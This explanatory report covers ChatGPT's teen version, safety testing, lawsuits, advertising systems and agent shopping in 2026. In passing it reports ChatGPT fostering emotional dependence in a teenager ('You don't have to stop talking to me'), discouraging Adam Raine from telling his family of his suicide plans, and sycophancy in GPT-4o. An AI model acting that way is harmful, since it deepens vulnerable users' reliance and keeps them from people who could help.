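More than half of American teenagers regularly chat with AI companions, according to Common Sense Media (2026), and nearly a third find conversations with AI at least as satisfying as talking to friends. The Journal reported that Altman has called emotional over-reliance a "really common thing" among young people.

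### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It runs on the same models, with different settings and instructions. OpenAI gives users this version if they say they are under 18 or if its software estimates that they are, based on signals such as the topics they discuss and when they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised reminders to take breaks and more alerts for parents. It also said that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

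Common Sense Media's testing arm ran the same prompts on teenage accounts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in total. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The resulting report, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
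|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these resources, or a general medical one | 77% | 74% |
| Suggested talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance. The drop in hotline referrals, about twenty replies, is harder to dismiss as chance, especially as most of it came from a few conditions. For depression, the share of replies with a referral fell from 63% to 3%. The reviewers still judged much of the advice clinically sound. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings may not be the cause.

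The results on friendship bear more directly on engagement. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested 168 prompts about relationships and growing up on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers were much the same after the launch as before. When a tester wrote that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably refused romance but offered to keep chatting in a friendly way. Testers saw two break reminders across nearly 2,000 prompts. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that teenagers can also turn up ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm in the settings.

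In one test, a user posing as a teenager described hearing voices and going four days without sleep. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with a prompt to choose which of two responses they preferred. OpenAI collects these comparisons to judge new versions, and a person in a psychotic episode may well prefer the answer that agrees with them.

Age estimation also failed. Testers opened adult accounts, sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on topics such as locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version. Torney told Engadget, in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that OpenAI has published no error rates for the system. Estimating age is hard because a stricter filter would also put adults in the teenage version, and they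 would have to verify their age to leave it, but users who state their age should be an easy case.

Whether the parental alerts work is in dispute. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, for up to an hour each, and no parent received an alert. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. The controls take about three hours to start working after accounts are linked, a delay OpenAI added to its help pages only after the institute's tests. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for that long. OpenAI's objection weakens this result, but it doesn't affect the findings on hotlines, friendship or age.

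Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it reviews, which would, if anything, give it a reason to be lenient. But it is also a campaigning group, and its work attracts attention when the results are alarming. Its prompts and scores are specific enough for others to repeat the tests, which would be the best way to check its findings.

### Trusted Contact

Parental alerts don't cover adults, or teenagers whose parents haven't linked an account. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began an optional scheme for adults, described in its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they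 agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message with the general reason but no transcript.

The scheme works against engagement, because it sends people from the app to a friend. Its weakness is that users must set it up beforehand. Someone with delusions that their friends are plotting against them is unlikely to name one.

### Lawsuits and laws

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family what he was planning. His parents sued that August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, the kind that highly engaged users have. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San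 Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The father of a 15-year-old filed one of the newest.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states' main claim is that OpenAI falsely described its products as safe. They also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to raise engagement and build dependency. A state can probably win on the safety claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. The engagement claim depends more on what OpenAI's staff knew and intended, so internal messages like those the Times obtained would be important evidence.

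New York and California were the first states to pass laws specifically on companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users during long sessions that they are not talking to a human. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It has a similar rule on suicide and requires chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law's definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general assistant with a friendly personality may be covered.

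Both laws deal mainly with warnings and emergencies, and neither stops a company from choosing the version of a model that brings the most users back. A California ballot proposal of January 2026 went further. It would have required companies to check users' ages, banned advertising aimed at children and prohibited manipulation through emotional dependency, according to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the proposal. OpenAI supported it.

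## Advertising in a conversation

Companies usually make money from free users through advertising. The term covers four practices, and people who argue about adverts in assistants often mean different ones.

Suppose someone asks an assistant which mattress suits a bad back. With an advert beside the answer, the assistant gives its honest advice, and a labelled card from a mattress shop appears underneath. With a paid mention, the assistant names the shop's mattress in its advice because the shop has paid. With paid ranking, the assistant lists five mattresses that all deserve to be there, but a payment has moved one from fourth place to first. With targeting elsewhere, the chat contains no adverts, but the company uses what it learned from the chat to show the person mattress adverts on, say, Instagram the next day.

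People can recognise and discount a labelled ad card, but they can't detect paid ranking from a single answer, because an unpaid list might have had the same order. Detecting it requires experiments that compare many answers. In such experiments, models have often favoured a sponsor when instructed to. Targeting ads elsewhere doesn't change the advice, but it uses what the person said about their back for a purpose they may not have expected.

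OpenAI sells the labelled card and has ruled out paid mentions and paid ranking. Meta's main practice is targeting elsewhere.

### How ChatGPT came to carry adverts

In May 2024 Sam Altman called adverts "a last resort" for OpenAI, according to Windpress's *AI enters the auction* (2026). By October 2025 he was praising Instagram's adverts for showing him things he liked. That December he declared a "Red Alert" over growing competition and postponed side projects, including advertising, according to heise online's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*. But on 16 January 2026 Fidji Simo, then head of OpenAI's applications business, announced that ChatGPT would start testing adverts within weeks.

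A company calling advertising a last resort and then adopting it while losing billions is one of the clearer cases of commercial pressure, although Altman may simply have changed his mind.

Simo set out five principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

- Advertising has to support wider access to AI.
- Adverts do not influence answers, and OpenAI always labels them.
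- Advertisers never see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalisation and will always have some way to avoid adverts.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

The last promise covers only time spent, which is one measure of engagement. A target for daily users, like the 5% rise OpenAI wanted in late 2025, doesn't break it.

The test began on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026), John Battelle, a journalist who wrote a history of Google, found the adverts "harmless enough" but expected them to become much more aggressive. He pointed out that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying adverts, all of which it has since added.

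During the pilot, advertisers could pay only for each time an advert appeared, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). In May OpenAI let them pay per click instead and opened a website where any business could set up its own campaign. By the end of August most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for results such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). This matters for the third premise, about what the companies earn money from. A company paid per view earns the same whether or not the user clicks, but one paid per click has a reason to find out who will click, and one that sells results needs to know who will buy.

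By October, OpenAI was showing the adverts in 89 countries. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

Part of that growth probably came from Shopify, whose software runs online shops for many small businesses. In September 2026 OpenAI put a free ChatGPT Ads app in Shopify's app store. Merchants can use it to copy their products to ChatGPT, set a budget and show the products in labelled adverts, as BetaKit reported in *Shopify becomes OpenAI's first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (2026). The app launched in the United States, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other countries from 23 September. Shopify had already been working on ways for merchants to sell through ChatGPT without advertising. The same product could therefore appear in ChatGPT's unpaid product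 list and in the advert below it, which makes it more important to keep the two systems separate.

The same week, OpenAI announced another test in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on certain adverts can now talk to a Sponsored Agent, a chatbot paid for by the business. The person with the bad back would then get mattress advice from a mattress seller, in the same app that had just given them independent advice. This differs from a hidden paid mention because the user chose to click and the advertiser sees only the messages they send it, but it is much closer to one than a card with a picture is.

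### Income from adverts

Revenue from ChatGPT's adverts was running at about $100 million a year at the end of March 2026 and $1 billion a year by 31 August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). Shops spend heavily on advertising around Cyber Monday, so the $2 billion rate may be a better guide to an ordinary month.

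Actual income for the year will be much lower than either figure. Even if the annualised rate had been $1 billion from the first day of the test, $2 billion from September to November and $3 billion in December, the total would be only about $1.3 billion. In April OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from adverts in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI notches $1 billion ad milestone*.

OpenAI has also had to work to earn this revenue. In late August advertising agencies were complaining that they saw no results from ChatGPT adverts (MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*, 2026). OpenAI pointed to an online shop that made three dollars in sales for every dollar it spent, but one advertiser picked by the seller is weak evidence. By the autumn the company had cut its prices and hired from Meta (The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*). It also signed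 deals with two outside firms, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unsold advertising space. A business with unsold space gains little from showing more adverts per chat, but more from better targeting, which makes each space worth more to advertisers.

### The current rules

OpenAI shows adverts only on the Free and Go plans and when people use ChatGPT without logging in, and never in temporary chats. It also excludes accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, but its age estimates miss some teenagers, so some of them probably see adverts.

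OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that if personalisation is on, the advertising system can use past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier reactions to adverts. If it is off, OpenAI still shows adverts but bases them on the current chat and basic facts such as language and rough location. At first OpenAI did not offer personalised adverts in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Free users can also switch adverts off, but they then get fewer messages and lose access to some tools, such as image generation.

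OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, excludes adverts from chats involving political persuasion, grief, serious money trouble, emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and sensitive health conditions of the user, a relative or a close friend. A chat that mentions such a subject only in passing may still carry adverts. Someone who only asks which mattress suits a bad back might therefore see a mattress advert, but someone who describes years of disabling pain should not. Software judges the cases in between, and the policy does not give its error rate.

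OpenAI promises not to place adverts near conversations about personal health and not to give advertisers health information. Neither promise makes clear whether OpenAI can use a chat about back pain in March to personalise the advert beside a chat about furniture in April. Medical records that users link to ChatGPT come under separate limits.

Several rules have loosened since the test began. TechInformed listed the original limits in *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*, and OpenAI described others in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

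| | February 2026 | October to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out users | No adverts | Adverts suitable for all ages |
| Images | No adverts after ChatGPT makes an image | Adverts on trial while ChatGPT makes an image |
| Which advert comes first | The most relevant one | Relevance and the advertiser's bid both count |
| Health subjects | No adverts near health | No adverts near personal health conversations |

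Some health businesses can now advertise too. OpenAI considers American health insurers, hospitals, dentists and sellers of supplements or medical tests case by case.

### How the system chooses an advert

OpenAI published an outline of its system in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the order of events roughly as follows.

1. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find adverts that might fit.
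2. A language model trained for the job reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Other software checks whether each candidate is allowed, relevant and likely to get a response. It also applies the advertiser's budget and targeting, and removes duplicates.
4. An auction decides which advert appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A final check can remove an advert that is inappropriate or too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction for the advert, which goes below the reply.

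The standard auction in online advertising ranks each advert by its bid times its predicted click rate:

score = bid per click × predicted share of viewers who will click

The score is what the company can expect to earn from showing the advert once, if the advertiser pays its full bid. Google began ranking search adverts this way in 2002, though it has since added other factors. Ranking by bid alone would let a rich advertiser fill the page with adverts that nobody clicks, which would earn the company nothing.

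In a second-price auction, the winner pays only as much per click as it needs to beat the runner-up. That price is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's predicted click rate.

Here are three invented advertisers competing for the mattress question. The first pair of predictions and scores uses only the topic, mattresses. The second uses the whole chat, in which the person mentioned a sore back and a $900 budget.

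| Advertiser | Bid per click | Click rate, topic only | Score | Click rate, whole chat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress chain | $4 | 1.0% | 4.0 cents | 1.2% | 4.8 cents |
| Department store | $5 | 0.6% | 3.0 cents | 0.5% | 2.5 cents |
| Back-support specialist | $3 | 0.9% | 2.7 cents | 2.5% | 7.5 cents |

When the system uses only the topic, it picks the chain, which pays $3.00 for a click (3.0 cents divided by 1.0%). When it uses the whole chat, it picks the specialist, even though the specialist's bid is the lowest, and the specialist pays $1.92 for a click (4.8 cents divided by 2.5%). The company's expected income from each showing rises 60%, from 3.0 to 4.8 cents.

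The specialist's predicted click rate goes up because a prediction is an average over everyone the system can't tell apart. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people who ask about mattresses have a bad back, and that 2.5% of them would click on the specialist's advert, compared with 0.5% of the other 80. If the system can't distinguish the two groups, its best prediction for everyone is 0.9%. If it can identify the 20 from their chats, its prediction rises to 2.5% for them and falls to 0.5% for the rest, although nobody has become more likely to click. It can then show the specialist's advert to those 20 and use the space beside the other 80 chats for another advertiser.

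The case for advertising based on conversations is that the user in this example gets a more useful advert and the specialist finds a customer cheaply. But the extra income depends on what the user revealed, so the company has a reason to want users to reveal more. A good adviser would ask "Do you sleep on your side?" anyway. The answer also improves the prediction, and nobody could tell from the question alone whether that was part of why the assistant asked.

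### What OpenAI has and hasn't disclosed

In *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, a guide for advertisers, OpenAI describes its method as "a relevance-weighted, second-price auction" that aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. The guide suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. It doesn't define relevance or give its weight or the auction formula. If relevance means the predicted click rate, this is the standard auction. If it is a separate judgement of whether the advert would help the user, a useful advert could beat one that would earn more.

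OpenAI says its advertising system runs on separate models and code from the system that writes ChatGPT's replies, and that by default ChatGPT can't see which adverts appear below them. This is decent protection against paid mentions, because ChatGPT can't tailor a reply to suit an advertiser whose advert it can't see.

Advertising could still influence a model's answers even though the model never receives adverts as input. OpenAI already considers usage figures when choosing between versions of a model, as it did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. If managers also considered advertising income, they could end up choosing a version that tends to steer conversations towards things to buy. There's no evidence that OpenAI has done this, but its promise of independent answers would be more convincing if it ruled out using advertising income to choose between models.

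The privacy promise is similarly limited, because it covers data that leaves OpenAI but not data that comes in. Many advertisers' websites use OpenAI's Pixel, code that reports what visitors do there after they see or click an advert. OpenAI also offers custom audiences, which in online advertising are usually lists of people the advertiser already knows. OpenAI can therefore learn what some users bought as well as what they asked ChatGPT.

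Advertisers can also learn something from a click. They can describe the conversations in which they want an advert to appear and add a tracking tag to its link. A shop that runs one advert aimed at chats about sore backs and another aimed at chats about student rooms can tell which one a visitor clicked. The match is only approximate, since OpenAI treats these descriptions as hints. But if someone who clicked the first advert buys something, the shop can link their name and address to a fairly good guess that they have a sore back.

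### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of adverts. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers and product placements that users hadn't asked for. It argued that if someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without adverts can look for the cause, while one with adverts also has a reason to try to sell something. Anthropic then focused its first Super Bowl campaign on OpenAI's plans, as 杨 noted in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (2026). The campaign showed chatbots slipping sales pitches into personal advice. Altman called this dishonest, and he was right on the main point, because OpenAI had announced adverts beside answers, whereas the campaign showed paid mentions within them.

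Anthropic's pledge still holds, but it isn't permanent. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider. It also left open the possibility of Claude handling purchases that users ask for, so it hasn't ruled out fees on sales, which could raise some of the same problems as adverts.

Google has placed adverts in and around the AI-written summaries in Search since 2024. In 2025 it began testing them in AI Mode, the version of Search that works like a chat, and in January 2026 it began testing special discounts from advertisers for AI Mode users who seem ready to buy. Someone who asks AI Mode about mattresses may see labelled adverts between the paragraphs of the answer, where they are easier to confuse with the advice than they would be at the end.

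Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that there were no plans for adverts in the Gemini app and that he was surprised OpenAI had moved so early. Given the job listing reported on 5 December 2026, that is no longer the company's position, though it is not yet clear what the plan involves.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people say to Meta AI to help choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's example was a chat about hiking that leads to adverts for boots. Users can avoid this only by not talking to Meta AI. When the policy began, Meta left out the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and it said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to target adverts. Under that promise, the question about a mattress for a bad back could lead to adverts for mattresses but shouldn't lead to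 adverts for painkillers.

The policy still applies to Meta AI in most countries, but it excludes Muse chats by default. Meta is right to give Muse the stronger protection, because Muse can see people's email and payments.

### Hitzig's resignation and the case for free access

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned in the week the ChatGPT test began and explained why in an essay for the New York Times. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, their marriages and their beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had no other agenda. She objected to basing adverts on this "archive of human candor", arguing that they could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knew how to detect or prevent. She did not think adverts were immoral, and she accepted that AI was expensive to run.

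She expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, because a growing advertising business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent, since it once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and later abandoned both promises.

Ten months is long enough for a first check of her predictions. OpenAI has loosened its rules on images, logged-out users and bids, which is the kind of drift she predicted, and it made most of these changes while its advertising income was growing fast. But it still labels its adverts and keeps conversations from advertisers, and nobody has shown that an advertiser has changed an answer. Her more serious prediction, that OpenAI would break the principles themselves, hasn't come true, but she was predicting what OpenAI would do as a mature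 business under pressure from investors, and it isn't one yet.

OpenAI replies that the alternative is worse for people without money. Friar told an audience in Davos in January that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'* (2026). But OpenAI already lets free users turn adverts off and keep using ChatGPT with tighter limits, so accepting adverts gets them more messages and better tools rather than free access itself. OpenAI might not be able to offer that choice if everyone turned adverts off.

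Hitzig also rejected the idea that an assistant must either carry adverts or serve only the rich. She suggested that businesses which profit from AI could subsidise everyone else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and poor households. If OpenAI did carry adverts, she wanted an independent body with binding power over how it used conversations, or a trust that held the data on users' behalf.

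The subsidy is more realistic than it may sound. A surcharge of 8% to 12% on OpenAI's $25 billion a year of business sales would replace the $2 billion to $3 billion from adverts if no customers left. Some would leave, because Anthropic and Google sell competing models and wouldn't have to charge it. The plan would probably need a law that applied the surcharge to all three companies, like the law behind the telephone fund.

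## Buying through an assistant

Advertisers pay to reach people who are about to buy something. An assistant can also handle the purchase, which lets the company behind it charge for the sale itself. Someone who wants wireless headphones for under $150 can ask ChatGPT to find and compare some, then buy a pair on a shop's website. They can also pay without leaving the chat, or have an agent visit the shop's website and make the whole purchase for them.

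The shop sets the price in each case, but it learns less about the customer as the assistant does more.

| | Price | Data | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a product | The shop sets it | The assistant's company sees the search; the shop sees what the customer does after clicking | Deals with the shop from the click onwards |
| Paying in the chat | The shop sets it and may owe a fee | The assistant's company sees the search and the order; the shop gets what it needs to fill the order | Pays in the assistant, but goes to the shop for returns |
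| Handing the purchase to an agent | The shop sets it | The agent's company can see the search, the pages the agent visits and the order; the shop sees the agent's visit and the order | May never look at the shop's website, but goes to the shop for returns |

Shops have good reason to want customers on their own pages, where they can suggest a case to someone buying headphones, show adverts and get customers used to coming back.

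### Instant Checkout

OpenAI's first attempt to handle purchases was Instant Checkout, which let people pay in the chat. It opened to American users, including free users, on 29 September 2025. They could buy from US sellers on Etsy, and more than a million Shopify merchants were to follow, according to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025). Walmart's products arrived in November. That month, Target instead announced its own app inside ChatGPT, where people could fill a basket and pay through their Target account.

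Instant Checkout ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open set of rules for orders between assistants and shops. OpenAI wrote it with Stripe, a payments company. A purchase worked like this:

1. The shopper tapped "Buy" beside a product and confirmed the order, the address and the card.
2. ChatGPT sent the order to the shop's computers, which accepted or declined it.
3. The shop took payment through its usual payment company, using a payment token. The token stood in for the card and worked only for that shop and that amount.
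4. The shop sent the goods and dealt with any returns or complaints.

OpenAI charged shops a fee on each completed sale. It called the fee small, but ABC News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026) put it at 4%, which merchants considered too expensive. The fee on $150 headphones would be $6. OpenAI said the fee didn't affect users' prices, but a shop that paid it on many orders could raise its prices for everyone.

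OpenAI also said that it ranked products purely on relevance and gave no preference to those with Instant Checkout. But when several shops sold the same product, Instant Checkout was one of the factors it used to rank the shops. So shops that paid OpenAI's fee could have an advantage over others selling the same product. OpenAI said it did this to make buying easier for users, which is plausible, but the practice also made OpenAI more likely to earn the fee.

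### Walmart's trial

Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout. Shoppers who used it were about a third as likely to buy as those who clicked through to Walmart's own website, Albu (2026) reported in *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms*. Daniel Danker, who oversees product and design at Walmart, disclosed the result to WIRED in March 2026, according to PPC Land. He called the experience "unsatisfying".

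Danker gave the ratio but not the two rates. Suppose 3% of shoppers buy when they have to go to Walmart's website, each buyer spends $50, and Walmart paid the standard 4% fee. A retailer of its size may well have negotiated a lower fee.

| Per 1,000 shoppers | Walmart's website | Instant Checkout |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 30 | 10 |
| Sales | $1,500 | $500 |
| OpenAI's fee | None | $20 |
| Sales after the fee | $1,500 | $480 |

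Walmart's sales fall by $1,000, which is fifty times the fee. On these numbers, even a free checkout would have been a bad deal for Walmart. OpenAI earns two cents per shopper, and would have earned six if the chat had sold as well as the website.

This calculation counts everyone to whom ChatGPT showed a product. Briefly's *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal* quotes WIRED defining the conversion rate this way. Other reports are less clear. Search Engine Land, for instance, compared purchases in the chat with those made when users "clicked through", so the website's rate may cover only the people who clicked. That could reverse the result, because people who click are already more interested. If 200 of the 1,000 shoppers clicked and 3% of those bought something, the website would make 6 sales and the chat 10. The chat would make more sales whenever fewer than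 a third of shoppers clicked. WIRED's definition is probably the right one, because it is more explicit and because Walmart, which knows its own sales, dropped the feature.

Danker's explanation for the gap, one of several possible ones, is that Instant Checkout sold one item at a time, and shoppers feared that five items would arrive in five boxes. This makes sense for a shop where people buy toothpaste and batteries together. If it is right, the gap should be much smaller for products usually bought alone, such as televisions, so a breakdown by product type would be a good test.

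MarTech's *Walmart says ChatGPT checkout converted 3x worse than its own website* suggests instead that a retailer's own site gives people the context and trust they want when they pay. If so, the gap should shrink as people get used to assistants, which Muse's early shoppers seem to have done quickly.

The products may also have been different. Walmart compared items it sold in the chat with items that required a click, but didn't assign them at random. If the 200,000 products sold in the chat were less popular than the rest, they would have sold worse with any checkout. And someone who saw a product in ChatGPT, then opened the Walmart app to add it to their weekly order, may have counted as a lost sale.

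Walmart also had a reason to prefer its own checkout, since it was about to put its shopping assistant into ChatGPT. But OpenAI was giving up on Instant Checkout at the same time, and ABC News reported that the process was prone to errors and that few merchants had adopted it. The trial is good evidence that this version of in-chat payment was bad, but much weaker evidence about whether people will buy through assistants, because a company can fix errors and allow orders of more than one item.

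### Shops' own tools inside ChatGPT

OpenAI retired Instant Checkout in March 2026 and introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI left payment to the shops, which could build their own apps inside ChatGPT.

Walmart brought Sparky, the shopping assistant it already used on its website, to ChatGPT. Users sign in to their Walmart account from ChatGPT, and their cart there matches the one on Walmart's site. They pay in Walmart's own system, which solves the problem of items arriving in five boxes. ChatGPT subscribers got Sparky first, in March, and free users were due to get it in the spring. Walmart also planned a version for Gemini and was in talks with Anthropic about one for Claude. Sephora, a cosmetics chain, announced a ChatGPT app that includes its loyalty programme, according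 to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

Since August 2026, people have been able to type "@Safeway" in ChatGPT to plan meals, find ingredients and review their cart. They then pay on Safeway's own platform (PYMNTS's *Albertsons Lets Safeway Customers Shop Using ChatGPT* (2026)).

These tools give shops back direct contact with their customers and much of the data. A user who opens Sparky gets advice from an assistant that serves Walmart's interests, but the user knows that it belongs to Walmart. With this change, OpenAI gave up a fee on sales a month after it began testing adverts. Adverts then became its main way to earn money from shopping.

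### Google's and Microsoft's versions

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, shortly before OpenAI's launch. AP2 records the user's request in digital contracts that link the request to the final payment. According to VentureBeat, the contracts can cover a purchase that the agent makes later, when the user isn't there. At the time, OpenAI's protocol was already working in ChatGPT, with the user confirming each step, while AP2 had many financial backers but no consumer product.

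In January 2026 Google added the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers the rest of a sale, from finding a product to support after the purchase. Google developed it with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, and uses it for a checkout in AI Mode and Gemini. People can pay there with cards saved in Google Pay, and the shop remains the legal seller.

Microsoft launched Copilot Checkout the same month, with PayPal, Shopify and Stripe as partners. It also takes payment inside the chat and leaves the shop as the legal seller. The protocol that OpenAI wrote with Stripe works in Copilot too, according to Sacra's *Stripe powers agentic checkout in ChatGPT*, so it still has a use now that the product it was written for has ended.

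All three companies therefore agreed that the shop should control prices and returns. They differ more in their other sources of income. Google and Microsoft have large advertising businesses and can afford to treat checkout as a way to keep shoppers on their services. Conversion rates from Gemini or Copilot would help show whether Walmart's disappointing result was specific to ChatGPT.

### Visa's link to ChatGPT

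On 10 June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced that agents in ChatGPT would be able to pay at potentially any shop that takes Visa, which covers more than 175 million merchant locations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Instant Checkout had required each shop to join, whereas an ordinary card payment only requires the shop to accept cards and allow the agent to use its site.

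Visa's Jack Forestell gave the example of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, and ChatGPT finds and buys them. Users would set spending caps, limit which merchants the agent could use and decide which purchases needed their approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a disputed card payment (Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026)). The companies didn't disclose what merchants or customers would pay.

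### ChatGPT Wallet

The product that OpenAI released five months later was more cautious. ChatGPT Wallet, introduced on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, began with adult subscribers to the Pro plan in the United States, who can use it through their dots. A dot still can't buy the headphones on its own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describe the steps:

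1. The user adds a US-issued card once.
2. The dot helps to find the headphones and prepare the order.
3. The user reviews the items, the total and the selected card.
4. The user approves the purchase with a security check, such as a fingerprint or Face ID. This creates a record of what they authorised the agent to buy.
5. The card network issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
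6. The network charges the user's real card. Neither the dot nor the shop sees that card's details.

Because the token has the same parts as a card, shops can accept it with their existing systems. The user keeps the card's rewards, and its protections still apply if, say, the headphones are defective. The shop still controls the price, delivery and returns.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls the product the first wallet that both hides the real card from agents and requires a security check for every purchase. The security check matters more, because Muse already paid with one-time card numbers. Hiding the card number makes it harder to steal, but it doesn't stop an agent from choosing the wrong product. Only the user can catch that mistake, by reading the purchase details during review.

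OpenAI expects to relax this protection. Steele (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the company eventually wants users to delegate purchases entirely, approving them in advance within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Many people will probably want this. Most of ChatGPT's Health users had already chosen to skip repeated permission requests, and approving a routine purchase such as toilet paper every fortnight is at least as tedious. A limit of $30 a month on household goods would keep any mistake small, but a $2,000 limit on travel could allow a large one.

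OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. Although the company is losing a lot of money, charging a fee before shops have agreed to let agents in would be bad business, especially after merchants objected to its last fee. Chaya Nayak, who leads product for monetization and payments at OpenAI, said the aim was to focus on merchants and card networks and start building a good foundation.

OpenAI could cover its 2026 cash burn by earning $3.75 a month per free user. At Instant Checkout's 4% fee, a single $200 purchase would earn it $8, more than twice that amount.

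### Shops and airlines that block agents

Some shopping websites block agents by accident because their security software treats any automated visitor as an attack. Fraud systems may also cancel an agent's genuine order. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses on avoiding these problems and is working with several fraud-detection companies.

Other businesses block agents on purpose. Amazon asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse, and when Meta declined, it began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon said it did so because Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, appeared to store customers' login details and scraped data from their accounts. Amazon also said that agents bypassed the personalised parts of its pages. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods,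 because they go into secure storage that the agent can use without reading.

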